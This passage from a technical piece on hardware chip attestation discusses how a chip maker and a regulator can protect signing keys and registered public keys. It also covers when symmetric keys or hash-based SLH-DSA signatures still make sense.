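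The maker also has signing keys to protect. It uses one to certify that a public key belongs to a genuine chip, and anyone who stole it could certify keys for chips that do not exist. The regulator can limit this danger by accepting only public keys that it registered when the chips were made. Theft of the maker's firmware key would be more dangerous, because the thief could sign firmware that sends false reports or, in some designs, reveals the chip's private key, and every chip of that model might accept it.

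These few keys are much easier to protect than ten million chip secrets that a verifier uses every day. The maker needs them only in the factory and when it releases firmware, so it can keep them in offline HSMs. Thales' *Caliptra Compliance and Cryptographic Security* advertises HSMs that support ML-DSA for this purpose.

The regulator must also protect its list of public keys against tampering. A bribed factory worker could enter the public key of an ordinary computer under a real chip's serial number, and the computer would pass every check. Publishing a hash of the list would expose later changes but not a false entry already in it.

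### Where symmetric keys still make sense

Symmetric keys remain useful when they are temporary, like the session keys in the 5G CATS design. Permanent symmetric keys make sense for devices with little power, memory or bandwidth, such as SIM cards and small sensors.

An older chip that has a secret in its fuses and cannot run new signing software may also have to rely on a permanent symmetric key. The regulator should then keep its copy of the key in an HSM that generates the challenges and never outputs the correct responses.

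Symmetric keys could also serve as insurance in case someone finds a way to break lattice signatures. A chip could instead have a second key pair for SLH-DSA, a slow signature scheme whose security depends only on a hash function. The regulator would need to store another 32- or 64-byte public key for each chip, but no secrets.
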